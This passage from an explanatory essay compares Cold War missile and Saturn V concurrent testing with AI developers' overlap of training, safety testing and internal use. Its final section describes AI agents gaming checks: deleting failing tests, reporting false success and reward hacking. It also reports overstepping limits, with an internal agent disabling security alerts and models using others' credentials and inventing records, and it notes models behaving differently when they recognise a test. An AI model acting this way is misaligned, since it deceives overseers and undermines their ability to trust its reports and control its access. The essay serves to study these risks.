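But the model assumes that one failure is enough to identify a fault. If failures of the complete rocket were so confusing that each fault took more than three extra flights to identify, the saving would disappear.

According to Seamans, Mueller also said that the rocket's reliability had to come from careful design, spare systems, quality control and ground tests, not from repeated flights. As with Atlas, the arithmetic supports him. Marshall's reliability goal for the Saturn V was 99 percent. Ten successful flights in a row would have shown only that reliability was above 79 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Demonstrating 99 percent at the same confidence level would have taken 230 flights without a failure.

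### Titan II or Minuteman?

NASA's histories disagree about where all-up testing began. The Saturn history says the Air Force introduced it on Titan II and was writing it into the plan for Minuteman, while the history of the Apollo launch site says Minuteman came first. The launch dates favor Minuteman, which first flew in February 1961 with all three stages live. Titan II did not fly until March 1962, though its planners may have had the idea first.

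Minuteman may have been the model for testing the whole Saturn V at once. Its first complete flight succeeded, but it was an imperfect model because its solid-fuel stages were much simpler than the Saturn V's.

Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V program at Marshall, made this point to Seamans in December 1963. He showed Seamans a model of the Saturn V beside a much smaller model of the Minuteman at the same scale, explained the difference, and said, "Now really, Bob!" Seamans saw what he meant. Rudolph then repeated the demonstration for Mueller, who answered, "So what?"

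### Marshall's objections

Rudolph was far from alone. In NASA's *Managing the Moon Program* (1999), the record of a 1989 workshop, Mueller remembers the reaction to his methods as "downright disbelief". One participant in Marshall's discussions could not recall anyone who thought all-up testing was a good idea or would work.

They had sound reasons. When each flight makes only one major change, investigators know where to look after a failure. If a rocket with one new stage explodes, the fault is probably in that stage or where it joins the others. The first Saturn V would launch from a new pad with two stages that had never flown. The second stage, which had five hydrogen engines, particularly worried Marshall. An early explosion could also leave investigators with too little data, as the Atlas planners had feared. Walter Haeussermann, who ran Marshall's guidance laboratory, asked how anyone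 could estimate the chance of success for a first stage that had never flown. A failure would also be expensive, since the first Saturn V and its spacecraft cost about $180 million.

Von Braun gave in within about a week. On 8 November he wrote to Mueller that there was no fundamental reason not to fly all-up, but asked NASA to keep a fallback plan. He also told Mueller that his team was "solidly behind" the idea, which was untrue. Dieter Grau, who ran quality control at Marshall, later wrote that Mueller could not guarantee success and his opponents could not guarantee failure, so von Braun decided to share the risk. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), Ernst Stuhlinger, another member of the team, recalled that Mueller had convinced them with a psychological rather than a technical argument.

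American Spacecraft's *Building Saturn* describes this clash over testing as a bigger problem for the Saturn V than the rocket's hardware. That seems exaggerated, given how much trouble the second stage later caused.

### Step by step on the ground

Engineers could tolerate all-up testing because they still tested step by step, mostly on the ground. They fired each engine separately, then each complete stage on a stand. The first stage's F-1 engines ran for about 150 seconds in flight, but each averaged 650 seconds of firing before launch. Marshall also built a simulator that exercised the main systems of all three stages together. In May 1966, the launch crews in Florida began rehearsing with a full-size stand-in for the rocket.

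The pressure waves that worried the Polaris engineers could also destroy a liquid-fuel engine in less than half a second. Johnson writes that mathematical analysis was little help, so von Braun's engineers set off small bombs in the exhaust to create the disturbance and see whether the engine recovered. They modified the F-1 until it could settle down in about a tenth of a second. Setting off bombs was a better test than waiting for a disturbance to occur, because an engine could run smoothly many times without showing whether it would survive one.

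The engineers wanted enough measurements to identify anything that went wrong in flight. The first Saturn V carried instruments for about 2,860, and it could transmit the equivalent of about 300 printed pages of data every second, compared with one page for the Mercury capsules. This was the main answer to the objection about diagnosis, although a sudden explosion could cut the record short.

Engineers could test for other problems only in flight. Johnson gives the example of "pogo", in which the engines and the rocket's structure make each other vibrate lengthwise. A test stand could not reproduce this because it grips the stage and changes how it vibrates.

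### The Phillips review

Ground testing works only if factories build flight hardware as carefully as the hardware that passed the tests. NASA had doubts about North American Aviation, which was building the Saturn V's second stage and the Apollo capsule. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Apollo program director, led a team to the company to find out why both were late and over budget. He wrote to its president that he was not satisfied with the progress of either.

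Mueller did not want the team's findings to circulate. He told Bergen that the report listed what was wrong without saying what to do about it, and that he dreaded having to explain it to Congress and the newspapers. He tried to have it replaced with a more constructive version and thought he had suppressed the original, but it came out in 1967 during the investigation of the Apollo fire. He later said that anyone in Washington with a problem should "tell everybody early rather than later".

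The review was useful inside NASA because Phillips and Mueller knew about the problems and could press North American to correct them. But Congress, which was paying for Apollo, couldn't judge whether the company was improving, because it didn't know about the review.

### The Apollo 1 fire

In January 1967, thirteen months after Phillips's review, a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a countdown rehearsal in Florida. Their capsule sat on a Saturn IB, a smaller rocket than the Saturn V. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no propellant. Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. The inner hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut during the fire. Removing it took at least 90 seconds even under good conditions, and the pressure burst the cabin about 15 seconds after the crew first reported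 the fire.

There is good evidence that the capsule was rushed. NASA's review board found that 113 significant engineering orders were still outstanding when North American delivered it. Engineers issued another 623 after delivery, 22 of which were not yet in the official configuration records. The board also criticized the workmanship. It never identified the exact source of the fire, but thought an electrical fault in the wiring was most likely. Repeatedly reworking wires in a cramped cabin makes damage more likely, so haste may well have helped cause the spark.

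It is a much weaker explanation for why the spark killed the crew. NASA had also used pure oxygen in Mercury and Gemini, partly to save weight, and had flown sixteen crews without a fire. Mueller told Bergen that NASA "really had no appreciation" of what a spark would do in such a cabin. Apollo's hatch opened inward partly because the hatch of Gus Grissom's Mercury capsule had blown open after splashdown in 1961, and the capsule sank. An inward-opening hatch could not come off so easily.

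A slower program might have kept both the oxygen and the hatch, because sixteen safe flights would have reassured its managers just as they reassured NASA's. With more time, somebody might have asked for a fire test under launch-pad conditions, but that test was short enough to fit into NASA's existing schedule. Schedule pressure probably contributed more to the spark than to the deaths. All-up testing of the Saturn V had little to do with the spark or the deaths.

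Afterward NASA redid the wiring, fitted a hatch that opened outward quickly, and mixed nitrogen into the cabin's oxygen on the launch pad. The first Apollo crew flew in October 1968, 21 months after the fire.

### Apollo 4

The first Saturn V was also in trouble. In March 1967 engineers counted about 1,200 problems with the rocket and planned to clear 80 a day. In June, after workers had stacked the stages, North American found about 80 flaws in the welds of a different second stage. The second stage in Florida had similar flaws, so workers took the stack apart. A practice countdown that should have lasted a week took three. Rudolph concluded that many production parts didn't meet the standards that the qualification tests had credited them with. This was a serious weakness in a plan that relied heavily on testing parts before flight.

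On 9 November 1967 the rocket flew as Apollo 4, and every stage worked. The third stage shut down, coasted for two orbits and restarted, as it would need to do on the way to the Moon. Only about 40 of the measurements were doubtful. In the firing room von Braun told Rudolph he would never have thought such a flight possible on the first try.

Apollo 4 was a great success for Mueller's plan, but it was only one flight. Low, the spacecraft manager, later called it almost perfect but still thought the repeat flight had proved very important.

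### Apollo 6

The second Saturn V flew as Apollo 6 on 4 April 1968. About two minutes after launch it began to vibrate lengthwise, roughly five times a second, a problem known as pogo. The first Saturn V had also vibrated this way, though less strongly. Then one of the second stage's five engines lost thrust and shut down, and another stopped about a second later. The guidance system kept the three remaining engines burning longer to make up for some of the loss, and the third stage reached an uneven orbit. The third stage then failed to restart, so it could not have sent a crew to the Moon. "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon," von Braun said, although he believed a crew would have returned safely.

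This was the kind of failure Marshall had feared, with several things going wrong in an almost entirely new rocket. But the engineers worked out the causes within months.

Sensors on the second stage had recorded cold gas flowing well before the first shutdown, which pointed to a liquid hydrogen leak, and then a burst of hot gas. The investigators concluded that a small fuel line feeding the engine's igniter had leaked and then broken. The signal to close that engine's oxygen valve went to the neighboring engine by mistake and shut it down too. The third stage's engine showed the same signs of a broken line.

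Engineers still had to find out why the lines broke. Each line had a bellows, a flexible accordion-like section, inside a metal braid. Rocketdyne, which made the engines, tested the lines at higher pressures and flow rates than they would meet in flight, and they survived. It then tested eight in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. In the earlier tests, the cold hydrogen had liquefied air around the bellows, and the liquid had collected under the braid and damped the vibration. This could not happen in space, where there was no air. The engineers replaced the bellows with bends in the pipe.

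The pogo had a different cause. The F-1 engines naturally pulsed at about 5.5 cycles a second. The rocket's own frequency changed as it burned propellant and reached 5.25 about 125 seconds into the flight, close enough for the two vibrations to reinforce each other. Engineers put pockets of helium gas in the liquid-oxygen lines to absorb the pulses.

Engineers had solved the hardest diagnostic problem of all-up testing, but they were lucky that the rocket stayed together and kept sending data. The astronaut Michael Collins, who later flew on Apollo 11, thought that if a Saturn V had blown up, fixing the problem would have taken several years.

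The broken igniter lines also show that one good flight is weak evidence of a rocket's reliability. The two Saturn Vs carried twelve of these engines, and two of the lines broke. If each line had a one-in-six chance of breaking, a flight with six engines would have about a one-in-three chance of showing nothing wrong, since (5/6)⁶ is about 0.33. The stage-by-stage plan would have flown more engines before anyone was aboard, though it would not necessarily have caught the fault sooner, since the same third stage had already flown in space on the Saturn IB.

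### A crew on the third rocket

After Apollo 4, Phillips had said that the third Saturn V would carry a crew if the second flight succeeded. Mueller's 1963 order had also assumed two successful flights before a crewed one. This was a sensible condition, but Apollo 6, the second flight, did not meet it. In September 1967 Robert Gilruth, the head of NASA's center in Houston, had argued for a third flight without a crew regardless of how the first two went.

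Even so, on 24 April 1968, less than three weeks after Apollo 6, Phillips recommended preparing the next rocket for a crew, with the option of changing back to an uncrewed flight. In August the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon, fell behind schedule. Low proposed sending the crew into orbit around the Moon without it. The same month, engineers fired a first stage with the helium system and a second stage with the new igniter lines, and both fixes worked.

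Mueller told Klesius that he had spent about four months looking for every way the flight could fail, and that NASA would not have gone if it had found one it could not fix. Grau was still uneasy when the contractors agreed that the rocket was ready, and von Braun let him check it once more from top to bottom. His staff found many small mistakes. NASA officially approved the lunar flight on 18 November. Engineers finished the last ground firings of the helium system and the new fuel lines on 18 December, three days before launch.

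Apollo 8 orbited the Moon on Christmas Eve, and its rocket showed no sign of pogo. NASA had relied on ground tests in place of a second successful test flight. For the igniter lines, the ground tests were a strong substitute, because the vacuum chamber had reproduced the failure and the engineers understood it. They were a weaker substitute for pogo because, as Johnson notes, engineers could test for pogo only in flight, and the first flight test of the remedy had three astronauts aboard.

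| Saturn V | Date in Mueller's 1963 order | Actual launch | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | January 1967 | November 1967 | None |
| Second | April 1967 | April 1968 | None |
| Third | July 1967 | December 1968 | First crew, orbited the Moon |
| Sixth | February 1968 | July 1969 | First landing |
| Seventh | April 1968, first crew | November 1969 | Second landing |

By 1968, keeping to the official plan of putting the first crew on the seventh rocket would almost certainly have meant missing Kennedy's deadline. Even at the pace NASA achieved, that rocket flew only six weeks before the end of the decade. NASA met the deadline by testing the whole rocket at once and by flying a crew after fewer test flights than its official schedule called for.

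### The Soviet N1

The Soviet Union also flew its Moon rocket, the N1, complete from the first launch. Its builders never fired the 30-engine first stage on the ground, because they decided not to spend the time and money on a big enough test stand. They also could not test the engines they were going to fly, because some of the valves worked only once and a fired engine could not be reused. By most accounts, the factory fired two engines from each batch of six and, if both worked, installed the other four.

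All four launches failed before the first stage had finished burning.

| Launch | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1969 | A fire broke out near the engines, and the control system shut them all down after about 69 seconds |
| July 1969 | An engine exploded at liftoff, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad |
| June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control and broke up after about 50 seconds |
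| November 1972 | The first stage exploded about 107 seconds into the flight, seconds before it was due to separate |

The N1 is the best evidence that ground firings made all-up testing workable, although other differences also mattered. The Soviet program started later, had less money and suffered from rivalry between its leading designers. Its chief, Sergei Korolev, died in 1966. The N1 also had many more engines that could fail. If each engine works 97 percent of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 14 percent in a group of five but 60 percent in a group of 30. The N1 could fly with a few engines off, but an exploding engine could damage the ones around it.

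Von Braun's old method of flying the first stage with dummy upper stages would not have saved the N1. The first stage would have failed in much the same ways, though each failure would have wasted less hardware. A test stand for the first stage might have exposed several of the problems without destroying a rocket. The builders had engines for the fifth N1 that they could test and then fly, but the Soviet leadership stopped the program in 1974, before that rocket was launched.

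## How much time overlap saved and what it cost

NASA sped up the Saturn V partly by cutting test flights. The Air Force saved time on its missiles mainly by starting production and construction before test flights had finished. A program that overlaps two phases by 18 months can finish at most 18 months sooner, and everything it builds in those months may need a retrofit.

### A simple model

Suppose a factory starts building missiles 18 months before testing ends and turns out 4 a month. By the end of the tests it has built 72. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the tests expose a fault in all of them, and that fixing it costs 30 percent of each missile's price. The expected cost of the retrofit, in missiles, is

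72 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.8

The overlap will cost the buyer either nothing or the price of 21.6 missiles. The expected cost over 18 months of overlap is the price of 0.6 of a missile per month. That is cheap only if the buyer fears an attack next year.

Now suppose the buyer wants 100 missiles, the fault makes all the early ones useless until they are retrofitted, and workers can retrofit 8 a month while the factory keeps building corrected ones.

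| Schedule | First usable missile | 100 usable missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Month 19 | Month 43 |
| Overlapped, no fault | Month 1 | Month 25 |
| Overlapped, fault found when testing ends | Month 19 | Month 27 |

In this example, the fault eliminates all the time saved on the first missile but only 2 of the 18 months saved on the full force. Overlap is therefore more dependable for getting a large force early than for getting a few working missiles early.

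Slowing production to one missile a month, which would have fit the Cook-Craigie plan better, lowers the expected cost of the mistake to 2.7 missiles, but it leaves the buyer with only 18 missiles when testing ends.

The model leaves out changes to the bases, which could cost a great deal, as they did for Atlas, and faults that nobody finds. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden fault that would stop half the missiles from working. On average, 3.6 of the 72 missiles would be duds (72 × 0.1 × 0.5), and this loss would not appear in the retrofit costs. A sequential program can miss faults too, but a program that has already built its force has less reason to look for them.

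### How much sooner did Atlas arrive?

Before the Teapot Committee met, Air Force planners expected Atlas to enter service around 1965. The Air Force declared it operational in September 1959, more than five years earlier. Concurrency can't explain the whole difference, because after planners made that forecast, the warhead shrank, the Air Force relaxed the accuracy requirement, Atlas got top priority and far more money, and Schriever's office no longer had to go through most of its reviewers.

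Building the Atlas launch sites early saved a little over two years, as roughly estimated from the program's dates. Work on facilities for operational missiles began in May 1957, 28 months before the Air Force declared Atlas operational. The Atlas D had met its test objectives by August 1959. If the Air Force had waited until then to start building, and construction had still taken 28 months, the first missiles would have gone on alert in about December 1961. The early start may have saved less time than this, since builders would probably have worked faster from final drawings.

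Atlas was also at its least reliable during those two years. Strategic Air Command's crews could not launch it dependably until Golden Ram ended in August 1961, only four months before the date imagined for a sequential program. A sequential program would also have had to train its crews, but on a missile that was changing less quickly. The overlap mostly provided two years of an unreliable deterrent, which was still useful if it frightened the Soviet Union.

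Comparing Atlas with other missiles doesn't help much, because their builders overlapped the work too.

| Missile | Go-ahead | Operational | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | May 1954 (top priority) | September 1959 | 5 years 4 months |
| R-7 (Soviet) | May 1954 | January 1960 | 5 years 8 months |
| Titan I | April 1955 | April 1962 | 7 years |
| Minuteman I | Early 1958 | Late 1962 | Under 5 years |

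In January 1957, before the R-7 had flown, the Soviet government decided to build a base for it at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. That August, the R-7 became the first ICBM to fly successfully, four months before Atlas. Yet it entered service about four months after Atlas, and the Soviet Union put only a handful on alert.

The Air Force overlapped the work on all three American missiles, but they took from under five years to seven. Money and priority account for some of the difference, since Titan lost both in 1956 and 1957. Minuteman took the least time, but it came after the other two, used simpler solid-fuel stages and could draw on what the Air Force had learned from them.

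Nobody built an ICBM sequentially in those years, so there is no sequential program to compare the concurrent ones with. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, found the same gap thirty years later, when the Pentagon proposed overlapped programs without sending Congress a sequential plan for the same weapon. Glass suggested that Congress request such a plan for the most concurrent and important programs, and that the Pentagon update it as the weapon developed. This would help, though the service that wanted the overlap would also estimate how long the sequential plan would take.

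### The economists' objection

RAND's economists thought the Air Force was committing itself when it knew least. Acquisition Talk names Burton Klein, Armen Alchian, Kenneth Arrow and Jack Hirshleifer among those who wanted a phased approach, with no production until thorough testing was finished. By the end of the 1950s, RAND's systems analysts, who planned future weapons in detail on paper, had come to agree.

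Klein's case rested on the uncertainty of early development, when nobody knows which design will work, how well it will perform or what it will cost, and estimates are often badly wrong. Building and testing a few examples is a cheap way to find out. A service that orders a factory and bases before testing spends that money when its estimates are least reliable. Klein's colleague Richard Nelson argued for parallel prototypes for the same reason.

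In the model, Klein's argument implies that a 50 percent chance of a retrofit is far too low for a really new weapon. Raising the chance to 95 percent nearly doubles the expected cost, to 20.5 missiles. Engineers changed Atlas often, which supports Klein's argument.

Defenders of overlap had better arguments than urgency alone. Acquisition Talk says it is hard to know whether a design can be produced in quantity until somebody tries, and gives Elon Musk's Starlink satellites as an example. The site argues that overlap works only when the builder gives up long-range planning of costs and performance and works by trial and error, building a simple version, testing it and building again. This approach suits small satellites much better than silos, because the owner can replace the satellites with improved ones instead of retrofitting them.

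Birchler, Groo and Christle (2009) collected more defenses of concurrency from Navy and Pentagon officials in *Design Build Concurrency*, a study for the Navy by the research organization CNA. If a shipyard has nothing to build while designers finish the next ship, skilled workers leave, and replacing them costs money. An aircraft executive added that parts can go out of production while a program waits. Engineers then have to substitute newer, less proven parts, so a delay meant to reduce risk can increase it.

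In the 1980s, Foote interviewed twenty managers of overlapped programs at the Air Force's aircraft development division. Most supported overlap if a threat to national security made it necessary. They were unlikely to condemn the practice, because they were all working on such programs and an officer of the division had recommended whom to interview.

### McNamara, Packard and the changing rules

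Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, wanted firmer control over what the services bought. Under phased planning, a service had to define a weapon's design, cost and schedule on paper and win approval before starting full development. Schriever's methods for planning and tracking a program helped McNamara exert this control. In the foreword to Johnson's history, Air Force Historian Richard Hallion notes the irony that McNamara used procedures Schriever had developed to escape central control to strengthen it.

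But requiring an approved paper plan is different from requiring a successful test. McNamara's Pentagon also introduced Total Package Procurement, which put a weapon's development and production under one fixed-price contract. Glass writes that this gave contractors a reason to hurry and to spend as little as possible on development, so in effect it encouraged overlap.

The Air Force moved up the C-5 cargo aircraft's entry into service from 1972 to 1969, and production began in 1968 after a shortened development phase. In July 1969, six months after the Air Force had agreed to buy a second batch, the wings cracked, and the aircraft needed an expensive modification. This failure is more worrying than one in a new kind of missile, because the C-5's technology was only moderately difficult.

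David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, reviewed the decade's programs in 1969 and blamed their troubles on starting production before engineers had finished development. He brought back fly-before-buy and set up a council to check that each phase had succeeded before the next began. In the early 1970s the services flew competing prototypes of an attack aircraft and a light fighter before choosing which to produce.

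Then people began to complain about delay. By one account that Foote cites, a weapon that once took five to seven years now took 12 to 15. Suppliers were partly responsible. Titanium forgings took 25 weeks to arrive in 1972 and 150 in 1980, so a manager who waited for the last test before ordering them would then wait almost three more years. (Ordering them early is a fairly cheap kind of overlap, because a forging that turns out to be the wrong shape costs much less than a finished aircraft.)

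In 1977 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended overlap again. It had reviewed 62 programs from 1940 onward and found no correlation between concurrency and meeting goals for cost, schedule or performance. In 1986 a presidential commission chaired by Packard recommended testing prototypes before production.

Two weapons had helped to turn opinion back against concurrency. The Air Force got permission to produce the B-1B bomber about three years before its development tests were due to finish, and serious problems with its equipment for jamming Soviet radar appeared several years later. The Army bought 146 DIVAD antiaircraft guns before the Pentagon canceled the program in August 1985, after tests raised doubts about whether the guns worked, especially at long range.

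So the policy changed direction roughly once a decade, toward more testing after failures and toward less after complaints that programs were slow.

### What the statistics show

Three studies looked for a pattern across many programs.

| Study | Programs | Measure of overlap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 1977 | 62, from 1940 to 1977 | Not given in detail | No correlation with meeting goals |
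| Glass, 1988 | 14, from the 1970s | Share of operational testing time left when production began | Weak link with cost growth, almost none with delay |
| Birchler and colleagues, 2009 | 28 that had reached service | Share of development money authorized in the same years as production money | No reliable link with cost growth |

Glass measured overlap as the share of initial operational testing that remained when officials approved production. In these tests, troops try out production models, or models close to them, under realistic conditions. If the tests run for 24 months and officials approve production after 8, 16 months remain and the program is 67 percent concurrent. He compared this percentage with the rise in each weapon's cost, adjusted for inflation and changes in quantity, and with the delay in its entry into service.

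The four most concurrent programs cost an average of 288 percent of the original estimate per weapon. The five in the middle averaged 233 percent, and the five least concurrent 193 percent. The averages rose with concurrency, but individual programs varied widely. The CH-47 helicopter and the Copperhead, a guided artillery shell, were both 67 percent concurrent, but the helicopter cost 141 percent of its estimate and the shell 527 percent.

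Across the 14 programs, the correlation between concurrency and cost growth was 0.38, so concurrency accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth. With so few programs, a correlation that large would turn up nearly one time in five even if the two were unrelated.

Glass reports a correlation of 0.12 between concurrency and delay, which is close to zero. He doesn't say whether it is positive or negative, but recalculating it from his figures gives −0.12, so the more concurrent programs slipped slightly less, though this is also weak evidence.

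His measure of delay also can't show whether overlap saves time, because it compares each program with its own plan. Suppose an overlapped program is scheduled for four years and takes six, while a sequential one is scheduled for seven and finishes on time. The overlapped program has slipped by 50 percent, but it still delivers its weapon a year sooner.

Birchler and colleagues expected a moderate amount of overlap to work best, since too little would drag a program out and too much would add technical risk, but they didn't find this. The one pattern that stood out ran counter to the usual warning against overlap. Production costs rose by an average of about 110 percent in programs with less than 30 percent planned overlap, compared with about 50 percent in the rest, when one extreme case was excluded.

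That result is weaker than it sounds. They picked the 30 percent dividing line after looking at the data, and the pattern did not appear in any of their other comparisons. Their measure also counted money for improving later models as overlap, even when the current model was finished.

A problem with both detailed studies is that managers choose how much to overlap. They may be more willing to start production early when the design is familiar and they expect few surprises. If so, the overlapped programs would have cost less anyway, which could hide harm done by the overlap.

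The studies are reasonably good evidence that overlap doesn't always ruin a program. They provide very little evidence about whether it saves time, and none about weapons as new as Atlas was in 1954.

### Harder to cancel

Both detailed studies also left out canceled programs, because they covered only weapons that reached service. If overlap leads to disasters that end in cancellation, neither study would include them. Birchler and colleagues acknowledge this problem. But overlap can also keep a bad program alive. Glass observed that few programs end once officials have approved even slow production.

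Part of the reason is that money already spent on a weapon makes finishing it cheaper relative to switching. Suppose a weapon and a rival design would each cost $10 billion to produce. Before production starts, the buyer can choose the better one. Once the buyer has spent $4 billion on the first weapon, finishing it costs $6 billion and switching still costs $10 billion, so the rival has to be worth $4 billion more to justify switching. A test result that would have changed the decision two years earlier no longer does, even though no one is being foolish or corrupt.

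Politics adds to this, because a production line employs people in many congressional districts and their representatives will defend it. Glass noted that contractors may favor overlap because it gets the government to commit production money sooner, and that managers may want to see the weapon delivered before they move to another job.

The same resistance can protect a good program. Fewer reviews and a shorter schedule leave fewer chances for budget cuts that disrupt the work and raise the final cost. But early production protects bad programs too, and the people running a program are badly placed to judge whether it deserves protection. Cancellation remains possible, as it was for DIVAD, but by then the Army had ordered 146 guns.

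Congress tried to limit the damage with the 1987 Defense Authorization Act, which bars a major program from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The rule is close to the Cook-Craigie plan of the 1950s, and it works only if the rate of production before that point is actually kept low.

### The F-35

Overlapping production with testing was costly for the F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the U.S. military and allied countries. By the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, Lockheed had delivered nearly a thousand. Testing had meanwhile revealed faults that required modifying aircraft already built. Officials projected in 2013 that reworking jets from the first ten production batches would cost about $1.7 billion.

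The more recent trouble comes from Block 4, a package of new weapons and other upgrades. It depends on new computer hardware and software called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3). Lockheed began building jets with the hardware before the software was ready. The Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s for a year, until July 2024, and then took them with what Defense One (2025) calls a "truncated" version of TR-3. Program officials expected Lockheed to start delivering combat-capable jets with TR-3 in 2026, three years late.

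GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts Block 4 more than $6 billion over its original cost estimate and at least five years behind schedule. The program now plans to drop some of the intended improvements. GAO also reports that Lockheed and the engine maker delivered aircraft an average of 238 days late in 2024, while the Pentagon still planned to increase production until 2032.

A finished jet can't do its full job until its software works, even though software should be the easiest thing to retrofit because installing it doesn't require cutting into the airframe. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2025 the fleet could perform all its assigned missions only 25 percent of the time, down from 38 percent in 2021. Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on new jets waiting for software. They also blamed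 scarce parts and corrosion, so overlap is only one cause, and GAO's figures don't separate it from the others.

### Sentinel

The Sentinel missile will replace Minuteman III, the current American ICBM. The Pentagon approved it for full development in 2020, on the assumption that the Air Force could reuse the Minuteman silos. In January 2024 its estimated cost exceeded the limits in the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to justify or cancel a program whose costs rise too far. The estimate had risen 81 percent, largely because the old silos turned out to be unusable, according to Defense One (2026). It is now at least $141 billion, up from about $78 billion. The Pentagon kept the program but withdrew its 2020 approval.

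In February 2026 GAO listed work the Air Force still had to do to regain that approval, including a schedule for the whole program, better software development tools and a final design for the launch facility. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) gives GAO's date for the first flight as March 2028, about four years late. But the Air Force told Stars and Stripes (2026) that it was confident in its own timeline, under which the missile could fly in 2027.

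By September the Air Force had stacked a full missile at Vandenberg and was planning the first flight for June 2027. Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reports that the Pentagon might restore its approval in December 2026. In its annual assessment that summer, GAO still found considerable uncertainty in the design, the construction and the supply of parts and workers. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* gives the early 2030s as the target for the first operational missiles.

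In October the Air Force gave notice that it would build new silos for Sentinel and redo its environmental review, which it expects to finish in the spring of 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. If these dates hold, the missile will fly about a year before the review of its silo sites is complete. By contrast, builders started on Titan I's silos before that missile flew.

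Sentinel is a poor example of the harm done by early production, because hardly any production has taken place. Its costs jumped because officials committed to a plan before anyone had properly checked the old silos. A more sequential program could have made the same mistake, since test flights in California would not have revealed the condition of the concrete in Montana's silos. A cheap inspection of enough silos before 2020 would have helped.

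Slow development is the general condition now. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, which GAO published in July 2026, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs. They take an average of more than 12 years to deliver a capability, as Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports. (That is the total time, and not the delay, despite the article's title.)

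The Pentagon has responded by putting more programs on a faster path meant to take no more than five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that some of them started with technologies that needed more than five years to mature, and recommends requiring programs to start with mature technology. Atlas started with mature engine technology, but its nose cone technology was not yet mature.

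## How AI developers already overlap building, safety work and use

AI developers, like Cold War missile builders, start later phases before finishing earlier ones. Their employees use new systems for real work while colleagues are still measuring how those systems behave and researchers are still inventing alignment techniques.

### What alignment and capabilities mean in practice

A large AI model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web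 browser, and work through many steps by itself. Frontier models are the most capable models at any time.

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a program that fails one of its tests. Whether the agent can find the bug depends on its capabilities. A capable agent could instead delete the test and report that everything works, and whether it does so depends on its alignment. To align the agent, developers could train the model on examples of admitting failure, or have a second model read the agent's work and flag deleted tests.

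The same training can affect both a model's capabilities and its alignment. When a model is trained to fix bugs and the grader checks only that no test fails, deleting a failing test scores as well as fixing the bug. A model that gets better at earning high scores may therefore also get better at cheating. This makes it hard to finish the capabilities first and add alignment afterward.

### From training to release

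OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

OpenAI starts safety testing long before a model is finished. During research, the model trains in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what it can reach. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it is least sure of the model's alignment. Its researchers track warning flags across training steps to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

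In internal deployment, employees use the model for their own work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. The company gets useful work from the model and also learns how it behaves. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent applied the instruction to security notifications as well and disabled the alerts.

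Internal use also overlaps with building the next model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's internal code. A model with a hidden fault could therefore damage its successor, for example by writing experiment code that gives misleading results, before anyone outside the company had seen either model. Engineers did not use Atlas to design Titan, so a fault in Atlas could not spread in this way.

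At external deployment, when the public gets the model, OpenAI publishes a safety report called a system card. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the day the company released the model. It covers the model's abilities in biology, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, along with safeguards and internal use.

Testing before release can't settle whether a model is aligned, for much the same reason that test flights could not prove a missile's reliability. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests have about a 90 percent chance of revealing no misbehavior (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). At a million tasks a day, the same model would misbehave about 100 times a day.

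A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. OpenAI found that models prone to reasoning about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what most people would expect. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often each would misbehave. The company also uses agents that search for misbehavior by repeatedly changing a task. These searches have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data.

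### Counterparts in the missile programs

| Missile programs | AI development | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced first version, such as Polaris A-1 | Limited use inside the company before release | The internal model may have fewer restrictions than the public one |
| Gate before the next step | Capability threshold | The threshold measures how dangerous the model could be, not how well it works as intended |
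| Reliability reports to Congress | System card | The company publishes it and chooses most of the tests |
| Retrofit | More training or new monitors | Much cheaper, but it can change behavior that was fine before |
| Configuration control | Records of what a misaligned model helped to make | Proposed only in September 2026 |

Fixing a model after release is easy compared with replacing a turbopump. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can update it for every user at once. But further training adjusts weights that affect many behaviors, so a new version may improve at one thing and get worse at another.

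### The gates in current policies

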